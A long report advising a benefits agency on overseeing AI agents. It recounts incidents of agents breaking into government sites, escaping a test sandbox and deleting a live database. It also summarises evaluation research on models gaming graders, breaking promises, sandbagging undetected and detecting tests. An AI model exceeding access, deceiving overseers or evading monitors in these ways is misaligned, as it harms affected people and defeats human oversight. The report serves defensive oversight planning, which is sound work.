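With delegated authority, the log already records the agent and the caseworker. It should also record the case, the model version, the old and new values and, for an automatic change, the official responsible. An auditor from outside the project could then pick 20 changes and try to reconstruct each one from the logs alone. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to make a human accountable for an agent's decisions. Canada's guide adds that when that person leaves, the agency should pause the agent unless someone else has explicitly taken over, a step that is easy to overlook when thousands of employees leave at once.

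Staff also need a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on its cooperation. They should test withdrawing its permission, including during a busy period, and record when the last change goes through. If they waited for 15-minute credentials to expire, an agent handling 200 cases an hour could complete 50 more. They also need to freeze any changes waiting for the next payment run.

When an agency stops the agent, people have to do its work. If a caseworker needs 12 minutes to handle a report without the agent (an illustrative figure), 1,600 reports take 320 hours, which would occupy 54 caseworkers for a six-hour day. An agency that had kept only 14 reviewers couldn't keep up with the reports.

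The remaining caseworkers may also be out of practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of automation erodes the skills people need to oversee it. Canada's guide suggests that experts occasionally do the agent's tasks by hand, which keeps them in practice and gives the agency results to compare with the agent's.

### Repairing what a wrong record caused

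Suppose the agent misreads a payslip and a caseworker approves cutting a claimant's payment from $820 to $420. The lower payment goes out. Eight working days after the cut, staff find the error and restore the entry to $820. The database is correct again, but the claimant is still $400 short and may have missed her rent.

Restoring the whole database from an earlier backup would be worse. It could erase eight days of genuine changes, nearly 13,000 of them at 1,600 a day. The agency needs to correct the affected entries individually and then deal with what happened while they were wrong:

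| Harm | Effect of restoring the entry | What the agency still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | Corrects the next payment | Send the missing $400 immediately and consider covering late fees |
| Overpayment | Stops further overpayments | Decide whether to recover the money, and how slowly |
| Wrong figure sent to a housing office | None at the housing office | Tell the office and confirm that it has corrected its decision |
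| Former partner's address disclosed | None | Warn him and help him stay safe |

The agency can rehearse most of this with invented claimants. Canada's guide suggests measuring the time to pause an agent, the time to fix a problem and the number of cases affected. A missed payment should count as fixed only when the replacement money would reach the claimant's bank account. An engineer might restore the entry in ten minutes, but the emergency payment might take three weeks and arrive after the claimant's rent is due.

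An agency can't reverse a disclosure, however much it rehearses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors particularly recommend human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, and Canada's guide calls for legal reviews to identify cases where an agency shouldn't use an agent at all because the result can't be fully undone. The risk of an irreversible disclosure is another reason not to let the benefits agent send messages, even once it can make small payment changes. Ordinary software can instead send a fixed notice containing only the claimant's new payment and how to challenge it.

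## Recorded incidents and the checks they bear on

Nobody appears to have published a case in which an AI agent with official access to tax, benefits or personnel records misused it. This is only weak evidence that such agents are safe, because few of them have this access yet and agencies seldom have to publish their failures. Most of the recorded government cases involve agents that got in from outside without any agency's permission. A few agents elsewhere have misused access they had been given. Those cases are closer to the benefits agency's problem but less well documented.

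### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and publishes spending figures on its Medicare Statistics Reporting Service website. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into that website. It was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

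Services Australia had given the agent no more access than it gives any other visitor. OpenAI was training and testing the agent, an experimental model meant only for internal use, without all the safeguards of its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026).

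The model had trouble finding the figure. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then turned to the Medicare portal, where it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. Still looking for the figure, it read source code, retrieved internal files and wrote to the server.

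OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files, but that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The main reason to believe this is that the portal holds statistics rather than patients' files.

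OpenAI's two accounts of what the agent took don't match. In its first notice, on 10 September, the company said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, and it mentioned only a small test file. By the end of the month, it said the agent had retrieved credentials and written files. Its investigation had probably progressed in between. But an agency needs to replace an exposed password or key quickly, because whoever obtained it may be able to use it months later, and the first notice gave Services Australia less reason to do so.

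#### Three months to a public announcement

In November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. The timeline below combines Information Age's account of these messages with reporting by the Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Dates are in eastern Australian time, which puts the agent's break-in in the early morning of 19 June.

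| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in their daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate |
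| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator have heard by this date |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach |

OpenAI notified the agency by email 83 days after the break-in. It took up to 54 of those days to find and document what had happened, in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and at least 29 more passed before it sent the email. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

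The government lost time too, because Services Australia waited 12 days to ask for details even though OpenAI's email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready to.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise this kind of incident. Officials did not consider the incident's wider implications early on because it was unclear how new it was. An earlier audit by the national audit office (ANAO) had rated Services Australia's handling of cyber security incidents as only partly effective.

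#### What the portal's own checks could have caught

No check on the agent could have helped Services Australia, because nobody had asked it to approve the agent. But the portal also had to pass checks, and a website that publishes harmless statistics is easy to underrate. Under the US method described earlier, officials could reasonably rate the confidentiality of those figures as low, but the credentials and source code on the same server deserved a higher rating. Integrity also mattered, because an intruder who can write files to a server may also be able to change the figures it publishes. Nobody has reported that the agent changed any figures.

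After the breach, the Australian government ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). PM&C's review recommends fewer old systems, fewer systems open to the internet, and a continued move to secure, centralised data environments. Centralising data would leave fewer neglected websites for an outside agent to find. It would also increase what an authorised agent could reach if its permissions were too broad, so the benefits agency shouldn't treat centralisation alone as a gain.

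#### Three other Australian bodies

OpenAI's review found activity at three more public bodies. None of it appears to have exposed records about individuals:

| Body | What the agents obtained | How they obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Configuration details, logs and website metadata | Through a public mapping tool, which gives every visitor's browser a credential |
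| Victorian Department of Health | Reporting configuration and combined survey statistics | With an access key that the agents found exposed |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Combined statistics that appear to have been public | Partly through outside browsing and download services |

It is debatable whether all of this was a breach. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of the Victorian information should have been public. In the crime bureau's case, the agent used a public tool, and the system returned operational logs that someone looking up burglary rates would never need. That is a failure of least privilege, which applies to anonymous visitors as much as to staff. Attempts to get past access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare failed.

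### US and Canadian government websites

On 25 September 2026, the day after Albanese's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted with US government websites in "unexpected ways". *OpenAI Says Its Agents Interacted in 'Unexpected Ways' With Government Sites* (Ruskin, 2026) identifies two sites belonging to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and one tied to Census Bureau data. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agents accessed data from both agencies and tried to hack an Education Department website.

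"Accessed" needn't mean that the agents took anything confidential. Both agencies exist partly to publish data, and researchers routinely download it. The best independent evidence comes from the nonprofit research lab Transluce. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) found no case of agents obtaining information that wasn't already public. But the study could cover only traffic that had left traces in two outside web services, so it might have missed a successful break-in by another route.

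The Education Department case is the best documented US case. The agents targeted a website that publishes civil rights data on schools, and they had no special access to it. On 17 June, they sent it more than 200,000 requests, an average of more than two a second. They also made one basic hacking attempt, which failed. The data they were looking for, on school counsellors and bullying related to race, seemed to match a question in a Google benchmark for web research. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026).

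Transluce told the department on 25 September, 100 days later. The department reviewed its systems and found no evidence of any effect on its services.

It is less certain whose agents they were. Some news outlets blamed OpenAI in their headlines, including Education Week in *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026). Transluce thought the tactics were consistent with earlier activity linked to the company, but did not confidently attribute the attempt to OpenAI. An agency that doesn't know which developer ran an agent can't ask that developer for its logs, which may be the only record of what the agent was trying to do.

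Cable and colleagues also describe a failed attempt to hack Library and Archives Canada, apparently in May, by agents looking for divorce statistics. Canada said it had no indication that anyone had compromised its systems, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026).

Besides these two attempts, the researchers found agents using aggressive methods that fell short of hacking but sometimes broke a website's stated rules. The targets included websites of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, and agencies in five states.

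Some of the agents sent their requests through a Portuguese web archive, which saves pages on demand. A government website would probably have recorded those visits as the archive's. The identity systems that NIST is working on would not have solved this, because an agent has to present its identity before anyone can check it. A website can still limit how many requests it accepts and refuse to return anything an anonymous visitor shouldn't see.

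### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their testing environment during internal capability tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*. This incident led OpenAI to look for cases like the Medicare one.

Experts disagree about how capable the agents were. OpenAI said the incident involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gave a more mixed assessment in a post-mortem that drew on nearly 700 chief information security officers. It found that the agents took "paths no human would take", according to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*. That should worry an agency even if many of those paths led nowhere, because security teams usually tune their alarms to how human intruders behave.

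The benefits agency plans to test its agent first by replaying closed cases in an isolated copy of the case system. In the break-in, OpenAI's testing environment failed to contain its agents, so the agency should have someone try to break out of the copy before putting any real files in it.

### Agents that misused access they had

One private-sector case involved PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. An AI agent was helping to write software in a test environment that was supposed to be separate from the company's live systems. It deleted the live customer database and the backup in nine seconds, according to Revolving Door Project's *The U.S. Government Isn’t Prepared To Protect Us From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

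That account is second-hand, from a watchdog group that opposes the US government's rapid adoption of AI. It doesn't explain how an agent in a test environment could reach live data, which is what an agency would most want to know. The group's conclusion that PocketOS "had covered all its bases" is hard to accept. If an agent in a test environment can delete the live database, the test and live systems aren't separate, and a backup that the same agent can delete offers little protection.

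When someone asked the agent to explain its action, it replied that it had "guessed instead of verifying". A model can produce a plausible explanation without any reliable record of what caused its action, so investigators should put much more weight on the logs and the permissions the agent held than on its explanation.

A caseworker watching the screen could hardly have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds. The benefits agent's writing account can only add a draft to an open case, so it can't delete the database. The agency should also keep its backups under a separate account that the agent's credentials can't access.

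The other case caused much less damage. An Australian's AI assistant had access to a gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes. It made unapproved changes to book outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. ABC News reported the case on 10 August 2026, and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published a notice about it the next day. ASD (2026) describes the behaviour as specification gaming, which means achieving the stated goal through a shortcut that the user didn't intend.

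The notice is based on the ABC's report and does not explain how the assistant was able to change another customer's entry. ASD advises people to keep a human involved in approving and monitoring what an agent does, particularly when it deals with other organisations or users. That would help if the user noticed what the agent was about to do, but the user got the class he wanted, and the person who lost her place had no say in the approval.

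The benefits agency could face the same problem as the gym if a claimant's own AI assistant tried to get her an earlier appointment by cancelling someone else's. The agency does not control that assistant, so its appointment system must refuse the cancellation. It should also notify anyone whose appointment is cancelled, since the claimant who benefits is unlikely to report the problem.

### Cases inside government

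Officials can give records to an AI tool without connecting it to any database. In Victoria, a child protection worker reportedly used ChatGPT, which had no access to the case system, to draft a report for the Children's Court. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 807*, the report contained errors and played down the risks to the child, and the worker allegedly shared sensitive information with OpenAI.

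An approved chatbot with proper terms on data storage could have prevented the disclosure, but it might have written the same misleading report. A privacy review of the tool would not have covered that second failure. To catch it, someone who knew the case would have had to compare the draft with the file before the report went to court.

In 2023, reviewers of Australian government grant applications reportedly pasted applicants' work into ChatGPT and similar tools to produce their assessments, according to the AI Incident Database's *government of australia*. This allegedly breached confidentiality. Agencies can block public chatbots on their own computers, but outside experts often use their own. The agency would then have to rely on a clear rule in the reviewers' terms, and it would struggle to detect violations.

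Neither of these cases involved an agent. The clearest case of agents misbehaving inside a government comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which helped develop the attacks on Claude described earlier. The institute reported that AI agents had behaved in unsanctioned ways during its own routine cyber security tests. Public Digital's *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience* (2026) praises the report's openness but warns against drawing the wrong lessons from it. The incident shows that even an organisation with unusual expertise in AI risks can have agents act outside the limits it set. It is poor evidence of how a benefits agent would behave, because it happened in cyber testing rather than casework.

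### How the incidents came to light

Services Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI, and Transluce brought its findings to the Education Department. Both agencies got the information from outside, months after the event. The public record therefore depends heavily on who looks for incidents and what they choose to publish.

This makes it hard to compare companies. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". That is reassuring only if Anthropic searched as thoroughly as OpenAI did. The PM&C review refers to comparable incidents outside Australia that both companies later disclosed. OpenAI is now checking its agents' tests as far back as November 2025, so its count may rise because it is searching more.

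The incidents do not give a reliable failure rate. There were a handful of break-ins among billions of runs, but many of those runs may have given the agent no reason or opportunity to break into anything. An agent that handles 400,000 reports a year in one case system also works under different conditions from a model that answers research questions across the whole internet.

Australia may eventually require companies to report such incidents. The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, one of which is to consider mandatory reporting within a fixed time. But accepting them creates no new duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

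The benefits agency could, without waiting for a law, use its contract to require the company that runs the model to report any unauthorised access to the agency's systems within 24 hours of discovering it, including access during training. The contract should name a security contact who is on duty at all hours, because a shorter deadline achieves little if the notice goes to an inbox that staff open once a day.

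### Which checks would have helped?

The table lists the checks relevant to each incident. The entries are judgements based on the public accounts, which are much more detailed for the Medicare portal than for PocketOS or the gym.

| Incident | Could have prevented it | Could have limited it | Revealed it, or could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Blocking the model's internet access during training; security testing of the portal | Keeping credentials and internal files off the public server | OpenAI's review revealed it; alarms for unexpected files could have done so sooner |
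| Education Department and Canadian archive | The same block on internet access | Limits on requests; the websites' defences appear to have held | Transluce's search of public web records |
| Hugging Face | Isolation that someone had tested | Cutting the agents' network access as soon as they left the testing environment | Alarms for unexpected traffic out of the testing environment |
| PocketOS | Credentials that work only in the test environment | Backups the agent couldn't delete | The missing data |
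| Gym waiting list | A booking system that lets customers change only their own entries | A way to restore the deleted entry | A notice to the customer who lost her place |
| Child protection report | An approved chatbot, for the disclosure; a check against the file, for the errors | Removing names and other identifying details first | A supervisor who knew the case |
| Grant reviews | Clear terms for reviewers, if they followed them | Sending each reviewer only the material they need | Possibly the wording of the assessments |

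Some of the checks described in earlier sections barely feature here. FedRAMP certification and privacy impact assessments apply to systems that an agency chooses to use, and most of these agents belonged to someone else. Those checks are missing from the table for that reason, and may still be useful for an agent that an agency approves. Human approval also has a small role, because nobody at Services Australia or the Education Department was asked to approve or refuse an agent's request.

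The Medicare case does suggest a test for an authorised agent. That agent began looking for other ways in when it couldn't find the figure it needed. Before launch, assessors could recreate this situation by giving the benefits agent a report that it can't finish within its permissions, for example because the payslip is in another claimant's file. The agent should stop and ask a caseworker. If it tries other accounts, files or tools, the gateway should block every attempt and alert staff straight away. The authorising official should see the test results before signing.

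## What alignment evaluations measure

Alignment evaluations examine how a model tends to behave when its instructions conflict with something else, usually finishing the task. A small example is a test of what the benefits agent does when it can't finish a report within its permissions. If the agent misreads monthly pay of $1,450 as $450, it has made an error. But suppose it reads the payslip correctly, finds that the tax check is out of service, and writes in the log that the check was fine. That is misaligned behaviour even if the payment is right, because the agent has deceived everyone who relies on the log. A prompt injection test wouldn't have revealed this problem, because nobody tricked the agent.

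Testers mainly use four methods:

| Method | What testers do | What they score | A version for the benefits agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged scenario | Create a situation in which breaking a rule would help the model | How often it breaks the rule | The tax check fails, and the agent has to record whether it ran |
| Automated audit | Have one AI model hold many conversations with another | Each conversation, usually with a further AI model as judge | An AI plays hundreds of claimants and caseworkers |
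| Test for gaming the grader | Change what the model has learned about how it is scored | How far its behaviour follows the scoring | Train a copy of the model on documents which say that graders reward closed cases |
| Review of past behaviour | Search records of what models did | The number and severity of incidents | Search a month of logs for false entries |

### Staged scenarios

A honeypot is a test scenario that offers a tempting way to break the rules. OpenAI built one to resemble the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in and used it to test GPT-6 Astra. Astra never misbehaved, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did 55.4% of the time. In a related test, other agents had left improper instructions on a message board. Sol followed them 52% of the time, and Astra never did.

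These zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model can learn to avoid failing in one recognisable situation without becoming more trustworthy in others. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI amended it to clarify which tests it had built after training, and how the honeypot related to training and to the break-in. OpenAI also added that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

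The two models differ much less in tests that resemble ordinary work. In a simulated deployment of OpenAI's coding agent, Astra took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to about half as often as Sol did. Milder problems were almost equally common with both models. The gap may be larger on the honeypot because it was easier to recognise as forbidden, or because Astra's training covered situations like it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's training has taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks. She also notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

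### Automated audits and a live test of the same model

An automated audit covers far more situations than people could write by hand. One AI model plays the user, often inventing documents and tool results as it goes, and the model being tested responds. This makes it easy to try thousands of variations. But an invented case file may be implausible enough for the tested model to notice, and an AI judge may overlook the same things as the model it judges.

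When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. The assessment tested for behaviour such as deceiving users and helping them misuse the model. Claude Fable 5, the version for general customers, is the same underlying model with more safeguards, so Anthropic expected a similar level of alignment.

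That August, the UK AI Security Institute reported much more worrying behaviour from Mythos 5 in the cyber security tests mentioned earlier. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, and ran the model without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

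Nine of 43 is 21%. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate for this hacking task was probably between 11% and 35%.

Both results can be accurate. An audit averages over many kinds of conversation, so it can give a low score to a model that behaves badly in one demanding type of task. If tasks like the institute's made up one in 1,000 audit conversations (an invented figure), a 21% failure rate on them would raise the overall rate by only 0.02 percentage points. An official who sees a low score should therefore ask for separate results on long tasks that involve tools and obstacles.

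Mythos 5 and at least one other Claude model caused problems that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's recent incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons its way to a convenient conclusion, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic knew about both tendencies before the incidents and had described them in earlier system cards.

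Either could affect the benefits agent. If a payslip were in a former partner's file, the agent might persuade itself that the two cases were linked and that it therefore had permission to look, but the gateway would still block the request.

### Does the model follow the user or the grader?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what they want, the model's behaviour doesn't show which it has learned.

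Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Their honesty test worked like this:

1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse.
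3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool. It then needed that tool to finish.
4. They compared how often each copy broke its promise.

They did this with an early and a late version of o3, an OpenAI model, taken from the same reinforcement learning run. Each percentage below comes from about 300 attempts:

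| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader was said to reward finishing | Promise broken when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. In one example, it recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the tests had to pass, made the promise and broke it. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

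They also measured coding style, which has no right answer. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks and users preferred double ones. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. A difference in percentages can be misleading here because a model that already uses single quotes 98% of the time can hardly use them more. The researchers converted each rate R to log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), and subtracted one from the other. On that scale, the promise results above would give gaps of about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one.

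On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided increasingly with the grader as training went on, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, how strongly the model favored one over the other changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the model had just become more responsive to documents in general by late in training.

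The researchers checked the method by training three copies of another OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the company's leadership. It identified the right party in most tests but often failed for the copy trained to please users.

The result is limited because these versions of o3 had no safety training and were not the product customers used. The increase was also clear in two of the four main coding tests but mixed in the other two. The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any invented documents as after it learned from them that the grader rewarded finishing. The documents that praised honesty did change its behaviour.

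Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a model in use as a kind of grader. The caseworker who approves the benefits agent's drafts could be one. An agent that aimed for her approval would write correct drafts when she checked the payslip, but it might write merely convincing ones if she read only the summary. This test requires retraining the model, so an agency that only rents the model would have to ask the developer to run it.

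### Reviewing what models have done

Reviewing past behaviour avoids having to invent a convincing situation, but reviewers have to find the relevant cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how difficult that is. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber security tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and identified a fourth case among them.

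Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training and testing. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases, and no others of similar or greater severity.

In all four cases, an outside company had built the test, told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and then mistakenly connected the test to the internet. The model's tools therefore had real effects, although it had reason to think they didn't. As with OpenAI's break-ins, the number of cases doesn't give a useful failure rate.

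The first scan was suited to finding break-ins but would miss most of the misconduct a benefits agency worries about. An agent that opened a neighbour's file in an internal database might leave no web address in the transcript. The agency would need to search for files opened outside the assigned case and log entries for checks that never ran.

OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use in external deployment for misalignment, which it says takes significant computing power. This should reveal problems that no tester thought of. For an agency, it also raises the earlier privacy question, since a monitor that examines the agent's work may have to process claimants' data.

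### How close the tests come to state records

The table gives the closest published test or case for five kinds of behaviour that would matter in a state database:

| Behaviour | Closest test or case | Tools and permissions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeding authorised access | UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 | Real internet access, cyber safeguards off | Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs |
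| Misusing identities | The same test | The same | Fake accounts, used to press a real developer |
| Leaking confidential data | OpenAI's office simulation, described earlier | Simulated email, project and sales tools | A rate of 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra on deliberately difficult tasks |
| Falsifying records | Report test by Højmark and colleagues | Simulated regulatory reports | The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader |
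| Hiding its own misconduct | A case in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos | A task whose answers the model wasn't supposed to see | The model obtained the answers and handed in a deliberately worse solution |

The last case is the most relevant to an auditor. Højmark and colleagues quote the model's reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent that reasoned this way about the benefits agency's weekly sample could keep its work looking ordinary. But this is one recorded case, so it doesn't show how often models reason this way.

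None of these tests gave a model legitimate access to a large set of personal records with narrow permissions, which is the benefits agent's situation. Nobody appears to have published how often a current model opens another person's file to make a task easier. There is also little evidence on whether an agent reports its own mistake when it finds one the next day, after a caseworker has approved the draft.

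### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that can tell may behave better in tests than it would in real use. Suppose, for example, that a model breaks a rule in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the tests, it will break the rule in 10% of the other 20%, so testers will see a failure rate of 2%, a fifth of the real rate. They can't correct for this unless they know how many tests the model recognised.

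The most direct way to look for awareness is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Højmark and colleagues report that, on tests designed to provoke this behaviour, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model aimed its final action at the grader without mentioning it.

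Researchers can also look in a model's internal activity for signs that it is aware of being graded. With Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found such signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When Anthropic altered Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training scores fell, so the representation was affecting what it did.

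These figures concern awareness of a grader, and the Claude figures come from training. They don't show what share of a finished alignment evaluation a current model would recognise as a test, which is what an official would want to know. Models can recognise even the tests of whether they follow a grader. In an example the researchers chose, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between users and the grader as a test and wrote its code the way users preferred.

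Good evaluation results can be hard to interpret, even for expert teams with access to the models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute published separate investigations of the Mythos 5 incident in October 2026. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, XenoSpectrum reports. But they disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

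Written reasoning may also be becoming less useful as evidence. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol did, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sandbag, or perform badly on purpose, without being detected. OpenAI wrote in the system card, as quoted by Transformer, that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The finding doesn't show that Astra sandbags by choice, only that it can when pushed. Still, it weakens any assurance that depends on the model having made an honest effort on its tests.

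### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies combine these tests with other evidence to judge the overall risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight main claims. One is that severe, hidden misalignment across most situations is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately corrupted training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. The alignment assessment alone supports only the weaker conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely". Anthropic also notes that evaluation awareness could be more common than it believes.

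In its Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous rating. METR published a review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

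Agreement based on a model's limited capabilities doesn't last, because a more capable version will need a new assessment that depends more on the alignment tests METR doubts. The capability argument could also be wrong, since a model that hid its abilities would look limited too. Anthropic addresses this by separately claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it accepts that they may have more than it believes.

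METR had raised a similar concern in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because evaluation awareness might have weakened the results (summarised in METR, 2026). The full *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) adds that METR would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. An agency that adopts a model on launch day doesn't have that evidence.

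The October review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't test the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. Its comments led to minor changes in wording and method but didn't alter any conclusion. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a reply. It has announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms in future.

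METR and Anthropic were also assessing catastrophes, mostly ones that could start with Anthropic's own use of its models. The report addresses harm from customers' use in a single sub-claim, that such harm is unlikely compared with harm from internal use. A thousand wrong benefit payments would be a serious failure for the agency but would not count as a catastrophe in this assessment. An official shouldn't read "low risk" in the report as a judgement about the benefits agent.

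### Who runs the tests

Developers run most alignment evaluations, and they also want to sell the models they evaluate. They have the best access to those models and can retrain copies, examine internal activity and search hundreds of millions of transcripts.

Outside evaluators have less to gain from a good result but often get much less access. Before the launch of Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks through the ordinary developer interface, with a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. The test measured capability, so it gave no evidence about whether the model would deceive anyone. METR also couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, because that required harder tasks. METR had broader access in the pilot exercise described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from agents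 used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Government bodies also test models. The UK AI Security Institute's work on Mythos 5 shows why this is useful, since it produced evidence that wasn't in the developer's launch material. CAISI is the natural US counterpart, but its published agent tests described earlier concern attackers rather than misalignment.

### What an agency can see

An agency buying a model can read the system card, any public risk report and the summaries that outside evaluators publish. It normally can't read the test transcripts, so it's hard for the agency to judge whether a staged scenario resembled its own work or whether an AI judge scored the model's behavior sensibly.

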